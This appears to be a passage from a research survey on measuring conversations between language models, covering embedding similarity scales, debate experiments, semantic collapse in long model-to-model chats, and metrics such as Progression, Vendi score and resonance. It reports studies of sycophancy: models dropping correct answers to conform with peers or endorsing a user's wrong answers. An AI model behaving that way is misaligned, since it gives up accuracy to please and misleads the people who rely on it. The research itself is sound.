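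The crowding in the E5 family comes from a training setting called the temperature. Contrastive training divides each cosine by the temperature, raises e to the result, and compares the value for a true pair with the values for mismatched pairs. At E5's temperature of 0.01, a true pair whose cosine is 0.05 higher than a mismatched pair's gets e⁵, or about 148, times the mismatched pair's weight. At a temperature of 0.05, the same gap gives a factor of e, or about 2.7. Because a small gap is enough at the low temperature, training does little to push unrelated texts further apart. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, one of the model's developers explains that the lower temperature squeezes the scores into a narrow range but improved the ranking of search results in early experiments.

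As a simple model of the cone's effect on the test dialogues, suppose that all embeddings share a common component large enough to give two unrelated messages a cosine of 0.75, about what GiliGold found for unrelated sentences. A cosine of c in the original dialogues then becomes 0.75 + 0.25c. The four totals become 3.00 for echo, 2.96 for contradiction, 2.73 for building and 2.25 for drift. The order is the same, but four exchanges of drift now score as much as three of perfect echo.

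### Correcting the scale

One remedy is to measure the average cosine μ between unrelated texts and remove it:

corrected cosine = (cosine − μ) / (1 − μ)

*Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) applies this kind of correction to the vectors inside language models. In several Qwen models, unrelated questions had average cosines above 0.90. With μ = 0.75, the correction returns the test dialogues to their original totals. Unrelated exchanges then add nothing to the score, so a pair of models can no longer gain points by prolonging them.

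Calibration fits the scores to human judgements. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six embedding models on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one model and 0.189 with another. One model, e5-base-v2, gave 82.6% of the pairs a cosine of at least 0.8, although people had rated only 24.5% of them that high. Yet its ranking of the pairs matched the human ranking slightly better than any other model's did.

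For each model, Tacheny fitted a rising curve that converts a cosine s into an estimate of the human rating. The simplest of the three kinds of curve was

g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

where a sets how far to stretch the model's narrow band of scores and b sets where the middle of the band falls. On new pairs from the same collection, the average error of e5-base-v2 fell from 0.354 to less than 0.02. On two collections whose raters had followed different instructions, the error after calibration was about 0.1 and 0.14. Anyone who wanted calibrated scores for conversations between language models would therefore need people to rate pairs of messages from such conversations.

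Neither correction changes the order of single exchanges, so an echoed reply outscores a constructive one before and after.

Replacing the cosine with another simple formula would not help much either. Parupudi tried nineteen formulas on nineteen embedding models. Some clearly beat the cosine when a few directions held most of the variation between vectors, as in GPT-2. Most models trained to compare texts spread their variation more evenly, even if all their vectors share a common component. On models with evenly spread variation, the best alternative improved the match with human ratings by only 0.001 on average.

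### Shuffled partners

Even on a corrected scale, some of the similarity between two messages comes from their shared subject rather than from the speakers' interaction. Wang and colleagues measured this part by pairing descriptions from different conversations. Both descriptions in a pair had to concern the same shape at a similar stage of the game, and where possible the researchers also matched the number of turns and the outcome. Among people, the researchers' software detected shared expressions in only 8 of the 21 artificial pairs, so nearly all the overlap between real partners came from their talking to each other.

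This control could not cover the first exchange in Furuya and Kitagawa's conversations. That exchange always begins with the same stock invitation, so a reply from any of a pair's five conversations is a real reply to it. The conversations would also need to be about the same question. If one is about complex numbers and another about whether mathematical reality exists, the control removes only what they share because both are about mathematics.

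In the test dialogues, two messages from different conversations on the same topic, each making its own point, have a cosine of 0.64. Subtracting this as a control from the cosine of the real messages leaves 0.36 per exchange for echo, 0.31 for contradiction and 0 for building. It leaves 0.17 for the version of the building dialogue in which speakers take up each other's points. The control therefore measures how much similarity comes from the interaction, but that amount is largest when one speaker copies the other.

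A study of grammar shows how much such a control can change how we interpret a result. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) analysed 707 everyday English dialogues between people in which language models had rewritten one speaker's later turns. Each of the eight models had a pretrained version, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, which has also learned to follow requests. Eberstadt broke each turn into grammatical rules, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase", and checked which rules from the human's last turn reappeared in the reply. As a control, Eberstadt compared the same reply with a human turn from an unrelated dialogue.

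All sixteen model versions reused more grammatical rules from the real preceding turn than from an unrelated one. Instruction tuning raised the odds that a given rule would reappear by 56%, but it also raised the overlap with unrelated turns, and the gap between the two shrank. The tuned models' replies contained more grammatical structure, which gave them more chances to match any turn. Among replies with the same number of rules, instruction tuning lowered the odds of reuse by about 40%.

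Eberstadt also embedded the turns and found that all sixteen model versions gave replies closer to the preceding turn than the human replies they replaced. The average difference in cosine similarity ranged from 0.018 to 0.104, and each instruction-tuned model's replies were closer than those of its pretrained counterpart. This part of the study had no unrelated turns for comparison, and the models' replies were limited to 40 tokens. Eberstadt therefore cautions that the models may have stayed closer to the subject without adapting to the speaker.

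## Do language models talking to each other drift into agreement?

Models that read each other's answers to quiz questions usually agree more afterwards, often without becoming more accurate. Conversations without a task also stay within a narrow range of meaning. But a single model that reads only its own output behaves in much the same way, so giving in to a partner cannot fully explain this behavior.

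### How debates lose a correct answer

Quiz questions allow the clearest test, because an answer key shows whether a model was right to change its mind. Yao and colleagues use the term disagreement collapse for a debate that begins with the models divided and at least one of them right, but does not end with all of them right. The disagreement collapse rate is

rate = (debates that begin this way and do not end in unanimous correct agreement) / (all debates that begin this way)

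Despite its name, the collapse rate also includes debates in which neither model gave way. For example, a debate counts as a collapse if one model keeps the right answer through every round and its partner keeps a wrong one.

Yao and colleagues define a second measure, the negative agreement rate, as how often an agent abandons a correct answer during a disagreement. Their formula counts debates in which at least one agent has the correct answer in one round and none has it in the next. This matches the definition when there are two agents, because only one of them can be right while they disagree. With three agents, two may be right, and the formula misses cases in which only one of those two abandons the correct answer.

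The debaters were copies of Qwen3-32B, copies of Llama 3.3-70B, or a mixture. They answered 1,000 questions from MMLU Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and CommonsenseQA (everyday-knowledge questions). Each debater first answered alone, then read the others' answers and reasons and answered again, over five rounds. The prompt presented the other answers as "additional advice", which encourages a model to use them.

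Two copies of Qwen failed to agree on the right answer in 63% of the divided debates on MMLU Pro and 82% of those on CommonsenseQA. For two copies of Llama, the rates were 62% and 86%. If one debater is right and the pair always chooses between their two answers by tossing a coin, the rate is 50%. The MMLU Pro rates are not far above that, and unresolved disputes could account for the difference. On CommonsenseQA, the pairs agreed on the right answer much less often than a coin toss would predict.

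Three copies of Qwen had lower rates, 32% and 43%. Yao and colleagues suggest that larger groups are more resilient to sycophancy. But a group of three can also reach the right answer through conformity, if two members start out right and the third follows them. Two debating copies scored 0.1 percentage points higher than a single Qwen model on MMLU Pro and 1.9 points lower on CommonsenseQA. Three copies scored 5.6 and 0.1 points higher than the single model. Choi and colleagues' results on voting suggest that three copies might have gained as much by voting without debate.

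In another version, a judge model read the debate and had to choose one debater's answer. This cut the collapse rate for two Qwen debaters on CommonsenseQA from 82% to 41%. Part of the drop is automatic, because the judge's decision settles every dispute. But accuracy also rose by three points, to 86.7%.

Yao and colleagues tested whether debaters gave up correct answers out of sycophancy by having GPT-5-mini read the debates and score each agent from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo). On CommonsenseQA, this score had a correlation of 0.902 with the negative agreement rate. For judges, the score's correlation with the collapse rate was 0.639.

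However, the two measures for debaters overlap. The scoring instructions for GPT-5-mini were to look for agents that changed their answers to match others, and abandoning a correct answer also requires changing it, so an agent that never changed its answer would score low on both. The correlation therefore doesn't show how many agents weighed a bad argument and found it convincing.

Yao and colleagues got more direct evidence of cause by varying how agreeable the models were. They wrote eight prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" who puts harmony ahead of accuracy, and tested every pairing of them in two-model debates. On CommonsenseQA, two Qwen copies scored between 82.0% and 83.9%, and did worst when both were peacemakers. A Qwen model paired with a Llama model scored between 79.0% and 82.1%, and did best when both were troublemakers. Making both debaters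 agreeable therefore does a little harm on these questions.

The largest gap between the best and worst combinations, 5.9 points, came from a Llama and Qwen pair on MMLU Pro. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers because many of the best combinations did. But the best of several dozen combinations will look good partly by luck. For the two Qwen copies on CommonsenseQA, the best combination scored only a quarter of a point higher than using no peacemaker or troublemaker prompts.

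### Debating compared with revising alone

A debate gives a model a second chance to answer and shows it other models' answers and reasoning. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated these effects. They ran teams of ten identical models for three rounds and took the most common final answer as the team's. In the debate condition, each agent saw the answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In the self-correction condition, each agent saw only its own previous answer and an instruction to revise it. In a third condition, agents saw reasoning about unrelated problems, which lengthened the prompt without revealing other agents' answers or reasoning about the question.

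The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B, all small by current standards. GSM-Hard contains school word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard covers difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic. Qwen answered 1,017 GSM-Hard problems, and the other five combinations of model and dataset used 100 questions each. In the table, agreement is the share of agents that gave the team's most common answer. All figures are percentages.

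| Test and model | Accuracy: one agent, one attempt | Accuracy: debate | Accuracy: unrelated reasoning | Accuracy: self-correction | Agreement: debate | Agreement: self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 83.5 | 73.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 42.3 | 55.2 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 67.6 | 46.5 |
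| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 90.1 | 81.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 79.6 | 64.0 |

Debate never beat self-correction, and it used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. In four of the six rows, debate usually did better than a single attempt by one agent, but self-correction did better still. Most of the benefit that researchers would credit to debate in a simpler experiment therefore came from revising and voting.

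In the Llama rows, debate raised agreement without improving accuracy. Compared with self-correction, agreement was 21 points higher on GSM-Hard and almost 16 points higher on MMLU-Hard. Accuracy was slightly lower on both tests, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three failure modes: sycophantic conformity, contextual fragility and consensus collapse. In sycophantic conformity, an agent uncritically adopts the majority's answer. They define its rate as the probability that an agent abandons its own reasoning for the most common peer answer of the previous round. This rate reached 85.5% for Qwen on MMLU-Hard, and was still 77.2% when each agent saw only two peers instead of nine.

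These conformity rates probably include many agents that already held the majority answer. In all six rows of the table, the conformity rate is 3 to 16 points below the agreement rate in debate, as we would expect if it mostly measured matching answers. Ten copies of one model also tend to answer alike without any contact. Under self-correction, where no agent saw another's work, Qwen's agreement on MMLU-Hard was already 81.7%. Debate added 8 points, which is a better estimate of the effect of talking than the conformity rate.

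Contextual fragility means that a longer prompt disrupts a model's reasoning, whatever the added text contains. The clearest case is Ministral on GSM-Hard, where agents abandoned correct answers 70% of the time after reading their peers' reasoning. Their agreement also fell from 55% to 42%, so they were not converging on a shared mistake. Accuracy dropped from 48.3% to 31.3% when the added reasoning was unrelated, and to 20.7% when it was relevant. More than half of the loss occurred even when agents learned nothing about their peers' opinions.

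Consensus collapse means the vote discards a correct answer that at least one agent produced. Bertalanič and Fortuna measure it by the oracle gap, the share of questions that at least one agent got right minus the share that the team got right. The gap was 32.3 points for Ministral on GSM-Hard and 24.3 for Llama on MMLU-Hard. On multiple-choice tests, luck accounts for some of the gap. Ten agents guessing at random among four options will include the right answer 1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 94% of the time, and no voting rule could tell which answer it was.

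Not every exchange did harm. On GSM-Hard, debating Qwen agents corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers and abandoned only 6.9% of their right ones. But Qwen teams did better when their agents revised alone, and better still when the agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. Bertalanič and Fortuna note that this reasoning may still have contained useful arithmetic steps.

### Warning models about their partners

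If models trust unreliable partners too much, telling them which partners are unreliable might help. Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Too Polite to Disagree* with six Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. A user proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, and each model replied only "correct" or "incorrect". In later rounds, each model saw its peers' verdicts and could change its own. In some discussions it also saw a label for each peer, from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic". The labels came from earlier tests of how readily each model endorsed a user's wrong answers.

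Without labels, accuracy fell over the rounds. With the most successful labels, the majority's final verdict was right 10.5 percentage points more often than without labels, and about 14 points more often on 15 new subjects. The labels also changed which models had influence. When the smallest Llama model switched to a verdict that a peer had held, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's share of the influence was 21% without labels and 10% with them.

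The user in this experiment was always wrong, so anything that made the models disagree with the user more often would have raised their accuracy. Kasprova and colleagues controlled for this with random labels, which carried the same warning about sycophancy but no real information. Random labels generally reduced endorsement of the user's answer too, but by less than the real ones, so the real labels probably contributed something beyond the warning.

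The labels measured sycophancy towards a user, which may differ from sycophancy towards another model. They may also have indicated which peers were competent, though they did not simply rank the models by size, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model endorsed wrong answers more often than smaller models did. The experiment shows that models can make better choices about which peers to follow, but they could not make constructive progress because they exchanged verdicts without reasons and so had no arguments to weigh.

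### A thousand rounds without a topic

Most long conversations have no correct answer to check against. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that had no assigned topic either. They told three copies of a model that they were in an "infinite space with no constraints or rules" and could do whatever they wanted. The researchers ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, three times each for 1,000 rounds. The agents could see recent messages and retrieve older ones from a memory, but received no new information from outside.

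Kong and colleagues embedded the text of every ten rounds as one block and measured each block's cosine distance from the first block. The distance rose early and then levelled off, with no reliable trend in the second half. Over the last 500 rounds, it averaged 0.192 across the 15 runs.

Meanwhile, the models kept introducing new words, and by round 500 an average run contained 3,572 different words. The rate of new words fell from 4.7 per 100 words in the first 200 rounds to 0.7 in the last 200. But the later rate was still twice what would be expected if words were drawn at random according to how often each appeared in the run. Kong and colleagues call this combination of a growing vocabulary and a limited range of meaning "semantic collapse".

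A distance of 0.192 is hard to interpret by itself, and it can't be compared with distances between single messages because pooling ten rounds of text smooths out the differences between them. To check that the distances reflected content, the researchers had two other models rate 200 pairs of blocks for similarity in meaning, without seeing the distances. The two models' ratings correlated with the distances at −0.86 and −0.72, so blocks that were further apart tended to differ more in meaning.

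A conversation can also stay close to its opening without narrowing, because its messages can remain just as varied. Kong and colleagues therefore measured the variety of short passages with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct meanings a set of texts contains. On a scale with a maximum of 1, the score fell only slightly, from 0.716 in the first third of a run to 0.696 in the last.

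A method that groups words that tend to occur together into topics, without using embeddings, showed a clearer change. It estimates how many topics a block effectively covers, and that number fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100.

### How people compare

To compare the models with people, Kong and colleagues had trios of models discuss six questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. They divided 20,000 tokens of each human and model discussion into short passages and measured how far the passages were from the opening one. The average distance was 0.507 for people and 0.367 for the models, and it was larger for people on all six questions.

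The Reddit threads had more contributors, many of whom may have been answering the question directly instead of replying to each other. That would produce variety without any conversation. Adjusting for the number of contributors reduced the difference only from 0.140 to 0.126, but the adjustment can't make a forum thread fully comparable to a conversation among three people.

A larger comparison, with 2,000 Reddit threads, suggests that "collapse" is a slightly misleading word. Here the researchers measured the distance between single messages and the first message:

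| Message | Reddit | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.690 | 0.283 |
| 92nd | 0.748 | 0.458 |

Over this stretch, the models' distance from their opening grew more than the Reddit users' did, but the models remained closer to their opening. The models' messages were longer, which can affect embedding distances. Adjusting for length reduced the average gap between people and models from 0.33 to between 0.21 and 0.25.

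The spread of passages in the six matched discussions supports the same conclusion. The models' average Vendi score was 0.249, less than half the human score of 0.562, and fell by only about 0.015 from the early to the late passages. Compared with people's passages, the models' mostly covered a narrow range from the start.

### Attempts to widen the conversation

Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention, usually with three runs of 200 rounds for each model and setting. None reliably broadened the conversation while keeping it coherent. Training a model for diversity, for example, made separate runs differ more from each other but reduced them to repetitive nonsense.

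Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, had a similar result. Increasing it from 0 to 2 multiplied Phi-4's vocabulary by about 36 but lowered its average distance from the opening from 0.15 to 0.02. At 2, Phi-4 produced fragments of code and of several languages. The embedding model placed blocks of this text very close together, presumably because they had little distinct meaning to encode.

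Mixing three different models did not reliably help, and neither did removing the agents' long-term memory or using models with fewer safety restrictions. Inserting unrelated passages into the prompts every 30 rounds shifted the conversation only briefly. A method of choosing words that penalised similarity to recent messages gave an average distance of 0.110, compared with 0.144 for ordinary generation, though a difference of that size could be chance.

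One intervention shows a weakness in measuring distance from the opening. Kong and colleagues had agents brainstorm about research as an explorer, a critic and a "branch keeper", and told them to keep several ideas alive. This reliably lowered the distance from the opening by about 0.11 for both GPT-5.6 Luna and Phi-4. But these agents had a subject from the start, so staying close to the first ten rounds partly meant staying on that subject, and a productive brainstorming session could therefore score lower than aimless talk.

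The experiments used only three runs per setting, so they could also miss real effects. Moving Phi-4 to AutoGen, another framework for running groups of agents, raised its average distance by 0.20. That increase is as large as the average distance in the main experiment, but it was not statistically significant because the runs varied so much.

### Loops and attractors

Conversations can also converge when the models haven't been trained to please anyone. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two base models without instruction tuning, Mistral Nemo Base 2407 and Llama 2 13B. Each model received the other's latest output, without a prompt, and continued it for up to 50 tokens. The researchers ran 50 conversations of 25 exchanges, starting from sentences in novels, news reports, scientific papers and other sources.

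In 35 of the 50 conversations, the models fell into repetition. One began with a remark about train stations at night and ended in a list of local places the speaker liked to visit, from the grocery store to the auto parts store. Each model saw only the last message, so once a phrase began to repeat, the model had little other text to lead it to a new subject.

Maiti and colleagues tried four measures, and the cosine distance between successive messages gave the clearest signal. It dropped sharply and stayed low in most of the repetitive conversations. Their detector flagged a conversation when the distance stayed below a cutoff for three steps in a row. An operator could use the same rule to catch loops, but not to find their cause.

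Other conversations settle into a characteristic way of talking without repeating a phrase. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes debates among seven models on 20 controversial topics. An attractor is a region that a system tends to enter from many starting points and then stay in. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation moved towards a region that depended more on the model than on the topic. When two different models debated, they usually ended up somewhere between their two regions, with one model having more influence than the other.

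The researchers centred the embeddings on each topic before comparing conversations, which removes much of what distinguishes one topic from another. The finding is therefore more about how the models debated than what they debated. The finding also gives another reason why two copies of a model can have a high cumulative similarity without either persuading the other.

Kong and colleagues also found that the models' writing stayed distinct. They trained a classifier to recognise which of five models had written a text and applied it throughout the 1,000-round runs. On average, it assigned the correct model a probability of 0.97 for texts by GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.99 for texts by Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.20 for random guessing. In a separate comparison of four models, all four asked more and asserted less over time, but they diverged on other dimensions. For instance, three became warmer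 in tone, while GPT-5.6 Luna became more detached.

### Convergence without sycophancy

Kong and colleagues tested whether sycophancy causes semantic collapse in one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used survey questions with one answer that matched the asker's stance and another that did not. From the model's internal activity on the two kinds of answer, they calculated a direction associated with matching the asker. They then pushed the model's activity the opposite way while it generated text, a technique called activation steering. This reduced the model's preference for matching answers by 58%.

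When three steered copies talked for 200 rounds, their average distance from the opening was 0.022 higher than without steering, well within the variation between runs. This is evidence against sycophancy as the main cause, but the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial contribution. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −0.04 to 0.09, and the model's average distance in ordinary generation was 0.144, so the data are compatible with an increase of more than half.

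The steering was also crude, making the model resist agreeing even with plain facts. When asked whether it agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, the steered model began its answer with "No", then said the statement was a fact and not open to disagreement. The steering targeted agreement with a user, and deference to another model may work differently.

Better evidence comes from Kong and colleagues' runs of single models that read only their own earlier output and so had no partner to agree with. As in the groups, the distance from the opening grew quickly at first and then more slowly. The average distance did not differ reliably between one agent and three for any of the four models.

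The way models use earlier text may explain part of this. Language models have components called attention heads, which draw information from earlier in the text. Some of these, called induction heads, find a previous occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to come next. Kong and colleagues ran transcripts through Llama-3-8B-Instruct and examined 759 cases in which a token had recurred. In 61% of them, the model's top prediction was the token that had most often followed it earlier.

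A phrase can reinforce itself in this way whether the model or its partner wrote it. Kong and colleagues present this as a possible explanation, because they observed that the heads were active but did not show that the conversation would stay broader without them.

The distance between messages could therefore fall because the models defer to each other, because they share habits, or because the text reinforces itself. The transcript alone may not distinguish these causes, but the controls in these experiments can help. If a model's messages become just as similar when it talks to itself, its partner's opinions aren't needed to explain the change. If the model keeps a correct answer when revising alone or reading unrelated text, but drops it after reading a partner's wrong answer, the partner's message is the likely cause. Even then, a bad argument may have persuaded the model, so a further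 test for deference is to show it the wrong answer without any argument.

Like cumulative similarity, Kong and colleagues' distances don't capture stance, so three agents that kept contradicting each other about one subject could score the same as three that agreed.

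## Can distance, spread or the path of a conversation show progress?

Measures that reward closeness between messages can favour echo. Several published measures reward distance instead, and they do give echo a low score. But a message can be far from earlier ones because it adds something useful or because it is unrelated to them, and distance alone does not separate the two cases.

### Distance from recent messages

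De Lima and Yang (2026), in *YIELD*, wanted to train language models to interview people. They collected 2,281 transcripts of people questioning people, including oral histories, news interviews and US Supreme Court arguments. They also devised a score called Progression to show whether a conversation moves forward or keeps covering the same ground. It is the average cosine distance between each message and the k messages before it, with older messages counting for less:

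P = average over t of [γD(t, t−1) + γ²D(t, t−2) + … + γᵏD(t, t−k)] / [γ + γ² + … + γᵏ]

Here D(t, t−1) is the cosine distance between message t and the one before it, and γ (at most 1) sets how quickly the weights shrink. De Lima and Yang used k = 5 and γ = 0.5, which puts just over half the weight on the message immediately before.

With k = 1, Progression is 1 minus the average cosine between neighbouring messages. The test dialogues then score 0 for echo, 0.05 for contradiction, 0.36 for building and 1 for drift. This reverses the ranking from cumulative similarity, so drift now comes first.

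A wider window helps detect stagnation when speakers alternate between two claims, because they keep returning to messages they have already sent. With k = 5 and γ = 0.5, the contradiction's score drops from 0.05 to 0.03. Drift still scores 1, because each of its messages is as far from the last five as from the last one.

Progression is also lower when speakers take up each other's points. In the version of the building dialogue where each message includes the partner's last point, the distance between neighbouring messages is only 0.19, about half what it is when the speakers ignore each other's points.

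De Lima and Yang's results show the problem with drift in real text. As a control, they shuffled the turns of their test dialogues. The shuffled dialogues scored 0.800 to 0.848, depending on the type of interview, while the real ones scored 0.713 to 0.755. De Lima and Yang therefore use the real scores as a reference range instead of treating a higher score as better. This suits their aim of imitating human interviewers. Anyone scoring two language models would also need a reference range, and would first have to decide which conversations between models are good enough to supply it.

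More troubling, the Progression scores conflicted with human ratings. De Lima and Yang had models write the sixth turn of an interview after reading the first five. Models that were prompted but not trained on the transcripts had the lowest Progression scores for every type of interview. But when crowd workers rated from 1 to 5 how well each question moved the conversation forward, the prompted models' questions had the highest average, 4.25, compared with 3.89 for the human interviewers' actual questions and about 3.7 for the trained models' questions.

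De Lima and Yang think the raters favoured longer and more polished questions. One of their printed examples suggests that uptake mattered as well. A NASA veteran mentioned the astronauts Charlie Bassett and Gus Grissom while describing hard times in the space program. The human interviewer replied only that things had worked out very well. The prompted model named both men and asked what it had been like to reach the goal and then see the program close. Reusing so much of the veteran's answer probably brought the question's embedding closer to it, even though the model was asking for more.

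### Counting distinct messages

Other measures estimate how varied the messages are as a set. Kong and colleagues used one of these, the Vendi score, on their thousand-round conversations. *The Vendi Score* (2022) adapts it from ecology, where a habitat with ten equally common species counts as having ten, but a habitat where nearly all the animals belong to one species counts as having little more than one.

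To compute the score for n messages, software fills an n-by-n table with the cosine between every two messages and divides every entry by n. It then finds the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1 and show how the messages' content is divided among independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−λ₁ ln λ₁ − λ₂ ln λ₂ − … − λₙ ln λₙ)

Six identical messages have one eigenvalue of 1 and five of 0, so their score is 1. Six unrelated messages have six eigenvalues of 1/6, so their score is 6. The building dialogue has one eigenvalue of 0.70, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and five of 0.06, which reflect the differences between the messages. Its score is 2.99, about the same as for three unrelated messages.

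| Dialogue | Cumulative similarity | Progression (k = 1) | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | 3.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Contradiction | 2.85 | 0.05 | 1.12 |
| Building | 1.92 | 0.36 | 2.99 |
| Building with uptake | 2.44 | 0.19 | 2.49 |
| Drift | 0 | 1 | 6.00 |

Like Progression, the Vendi score ranks drifting conversations highest and falls when the speakers take up each other's points. It also ignores the order of the messages. Shuffling them rearranges the table of similarities but leaves its eigenvalues unchanged, so an argument that leads to a conclusion scores the same as its messages in random order.

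The Vendi score can distinguish sets of messages that have the same average distance between pairs. Suppose two speakers each repeat one message three times, and the two messages are unrelated. The average distance is 0.6, because nine of the fifteen pairs are unrelated and six are identical. If six different messages all have a cosine of 0.4 with one another, the average distance is also 0.6, but the Vendi score is about 4.5, compared with 2 in the first case. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses the Vendi score for this reason, since it studies how many distinct ideas a debate produces. In one comparison, repeated with five embedding models, the same debate method had the highest score with all five.

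In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 diversity measures more systematically. They separated diversity into variety (the number of categories), balance (how evenly items are spread across them) and disparity (how different the categories are). For each component, they built sequences of five datasets of 10,000 items in which only that component changed, and checked whether each measure put the five in the right order. The datasets contained either artificial vectors or Wikipedia sentences labelled by topic.

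On the Wikipedia sentences, the Vendi score's rankings had an average correlation of 0.77 with the correct order. The best measure, Graph Entropy, which first links the embeddings into a network, reached 0.88. Su and colleagues advise against the average distance between pairs, whose correlation was about half as high on real text as on artificial vectors. They found no measure that responded to only one of the three components. Results also varied with the embedding model. The average distance, for instance, tracked variety and balance poorly with one model and reasonably well with another.

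These findings help in choosing a measure of variety, but in this benchmark a dataset counts as more diverse if it covers more topics, so a conversation that wandered from prisons to mathematics to fishing would count as a success. The datasets were also a thousand times larger than a ten-message conversation and consisted of single sentences, whereas models often send each other several paragraphs.

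The "effective number" of messages also depends on the embeddings' scale. If unrelated messages have a cosine of 0.75 instead of 0, as in the narrow cone described earlier, the drift dialogue's score falls from 6 to 2.3. Comparisons are safer when the embedding model and the number of texts stay fixed, as in Kong and colleagues' work. They drew ten passages at a time and divided the score by ten, so their averages correspond to about 7.2 distinct passages out of ten early in a run and 7.0 late in the run. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 0.03 to 0.38 of a passage.

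### What was new and what was kept

A measure of progress should give credit for new content only if the conversation then uses it. Barron, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Individuals, Institutions, and Innovation in the Debates of the French Revolution*, came close to this in a study of 44,913 speeches from the Revolution's first parliament. They used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, to describe each speech as a mixture of 100 topics. They then measured how surprising a speech with topic shares s₁, s₂ and so on would be to someone who expected the shares p₁, p₂ and so on of another speech:

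surprise = s₁ log₂(s₁/p₁) + s₂ log₂(s₂/p₂) + … + s₁₀₀ log₂(s₁₀₀/p₁₀₀)

Novelty and transience are a speech's average surprise compared with the w speeches before it and the w speeches after it, respectively. Resonance is novelty minus transience, so it is high when a speech differs from the speeches before it but resembles those after it.

For example, suppose one speech is 90% about taxes and 10% about the church, and the next is half about each. With a window of one, the second speech has a novelty of 0.74 bits. If a third speech is also half about each, the second has a transience of 0 and a resonance of 0.74. If the third goes back to 90% taxes, the second has a transience of 0.74 and a resonance of 0.

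Barron and colleagues found that the radicals Robespierre and Pétion were above average in both novelty and resonance. The conservatives Maury and Cazalès were well below average in novelty, but their speeches had more resonance than others of similar novelty. These conservatives kept debates on their existing course, which is useful in a long conversation between models, but Progression would penalise it.

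Resonance fails to show progress when a message settles the matter. Théodore Vernier, whom the parliament called on for his knowledge of taxation, gave speeches with high novelty and low resonance. Barron and colleagues suggest that specialists like him either lacked influence or answered questions so conclusively that the debate moved on. From late 1790, the parliament increasingly accepted committee proposals with little discussion. The most novel of these proposals had less resonance than other speeches of similar novelty, even though the committees were gaining power. In Project Vend, the remark about the Onion Futures Act was decisive, but it would have had little resonance if the agents stopped discussing onions after cancelling the contract.

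Resonance can also be high when a conversation drifts off topic and stays there. Suppose a dialogue built like the test dialogues has three messages that make one point about a topic, then three that make another. With cosine distance in place of the surprise formula and a window of two, the fourth message has a novelty of 0.36, a transience of 0 and a resonance of 0.36. If the last three messages are instead identical and off topic, the fourth has a resonance of 1. An agent that turned a business conversation towards "eternal transcendence" would therefore score very high on resonance if its partner followed.

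Two papers have adapted the method to people writing stories with a language model. One of them, *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), replaced the topic mixtures with the predictions of another language model, Mistral 7B. It measures a contribution's novelty by how poorly Mistral 7B predicts its words from the 128 tokens before it.

*Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) reports an average resonance of −0.38 for the human turns and −1.40 for the model's. Both are negative because, on average, both kinds of turn were easier to predict from the text before them than from the text after them. Human turns were harder to predict from the earlier text than the model's were, and easier to predict from the later text. People may have had better ideas, but Eberstadt's work suggests that a human turn may also persist simply because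 a model writes the next one, since models' replies tend to stay close to the preceding turn.

Resonance would need several changes to work on conversations between models. A ten-message conversation is too short to train a topic model on, so the topics or predictions must come from a model trained on other text. The context would need to be longer than 128 tokens, because many single messages from a model exceed that. With two speakers, transience should count only the partner's later messages, because a model that keeps repeating its own point would otherwise appear influential. Even then, the partner might have made the same point unprompted, so the measure would also need a control using partners from other conversations.

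When a window covers three messages on each side, only four messages in a ten-message conversation have complete windows. Resonance also depends on later messages, so it can't be used to detect a problem immediately.

Resonance doesn't give a whole conversation a useful score either. With cosine distance and a window of one, the novelty of each message equals the transience of the message before it, so adding up the resonances leaves only the difference between the first and last steps. The total is 0 for all four test dialogues because the steps within each dialogue are the same size.

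Barron and colleagues summarise a debate by how steeply resonance rises with novelty. They argue that a positive slope means the assembly favoured new patterns. But shuffled messages would usually give a positive slope too, because messages that happen to differ greatly from their predecessors will, on average, differ less from their successors, just as unusually tall parents tend to have shorter children. Anyone using the slope to compare pairs of models should therefore subtract the slope for the same messages in random order, and pool many conversations for each pair.

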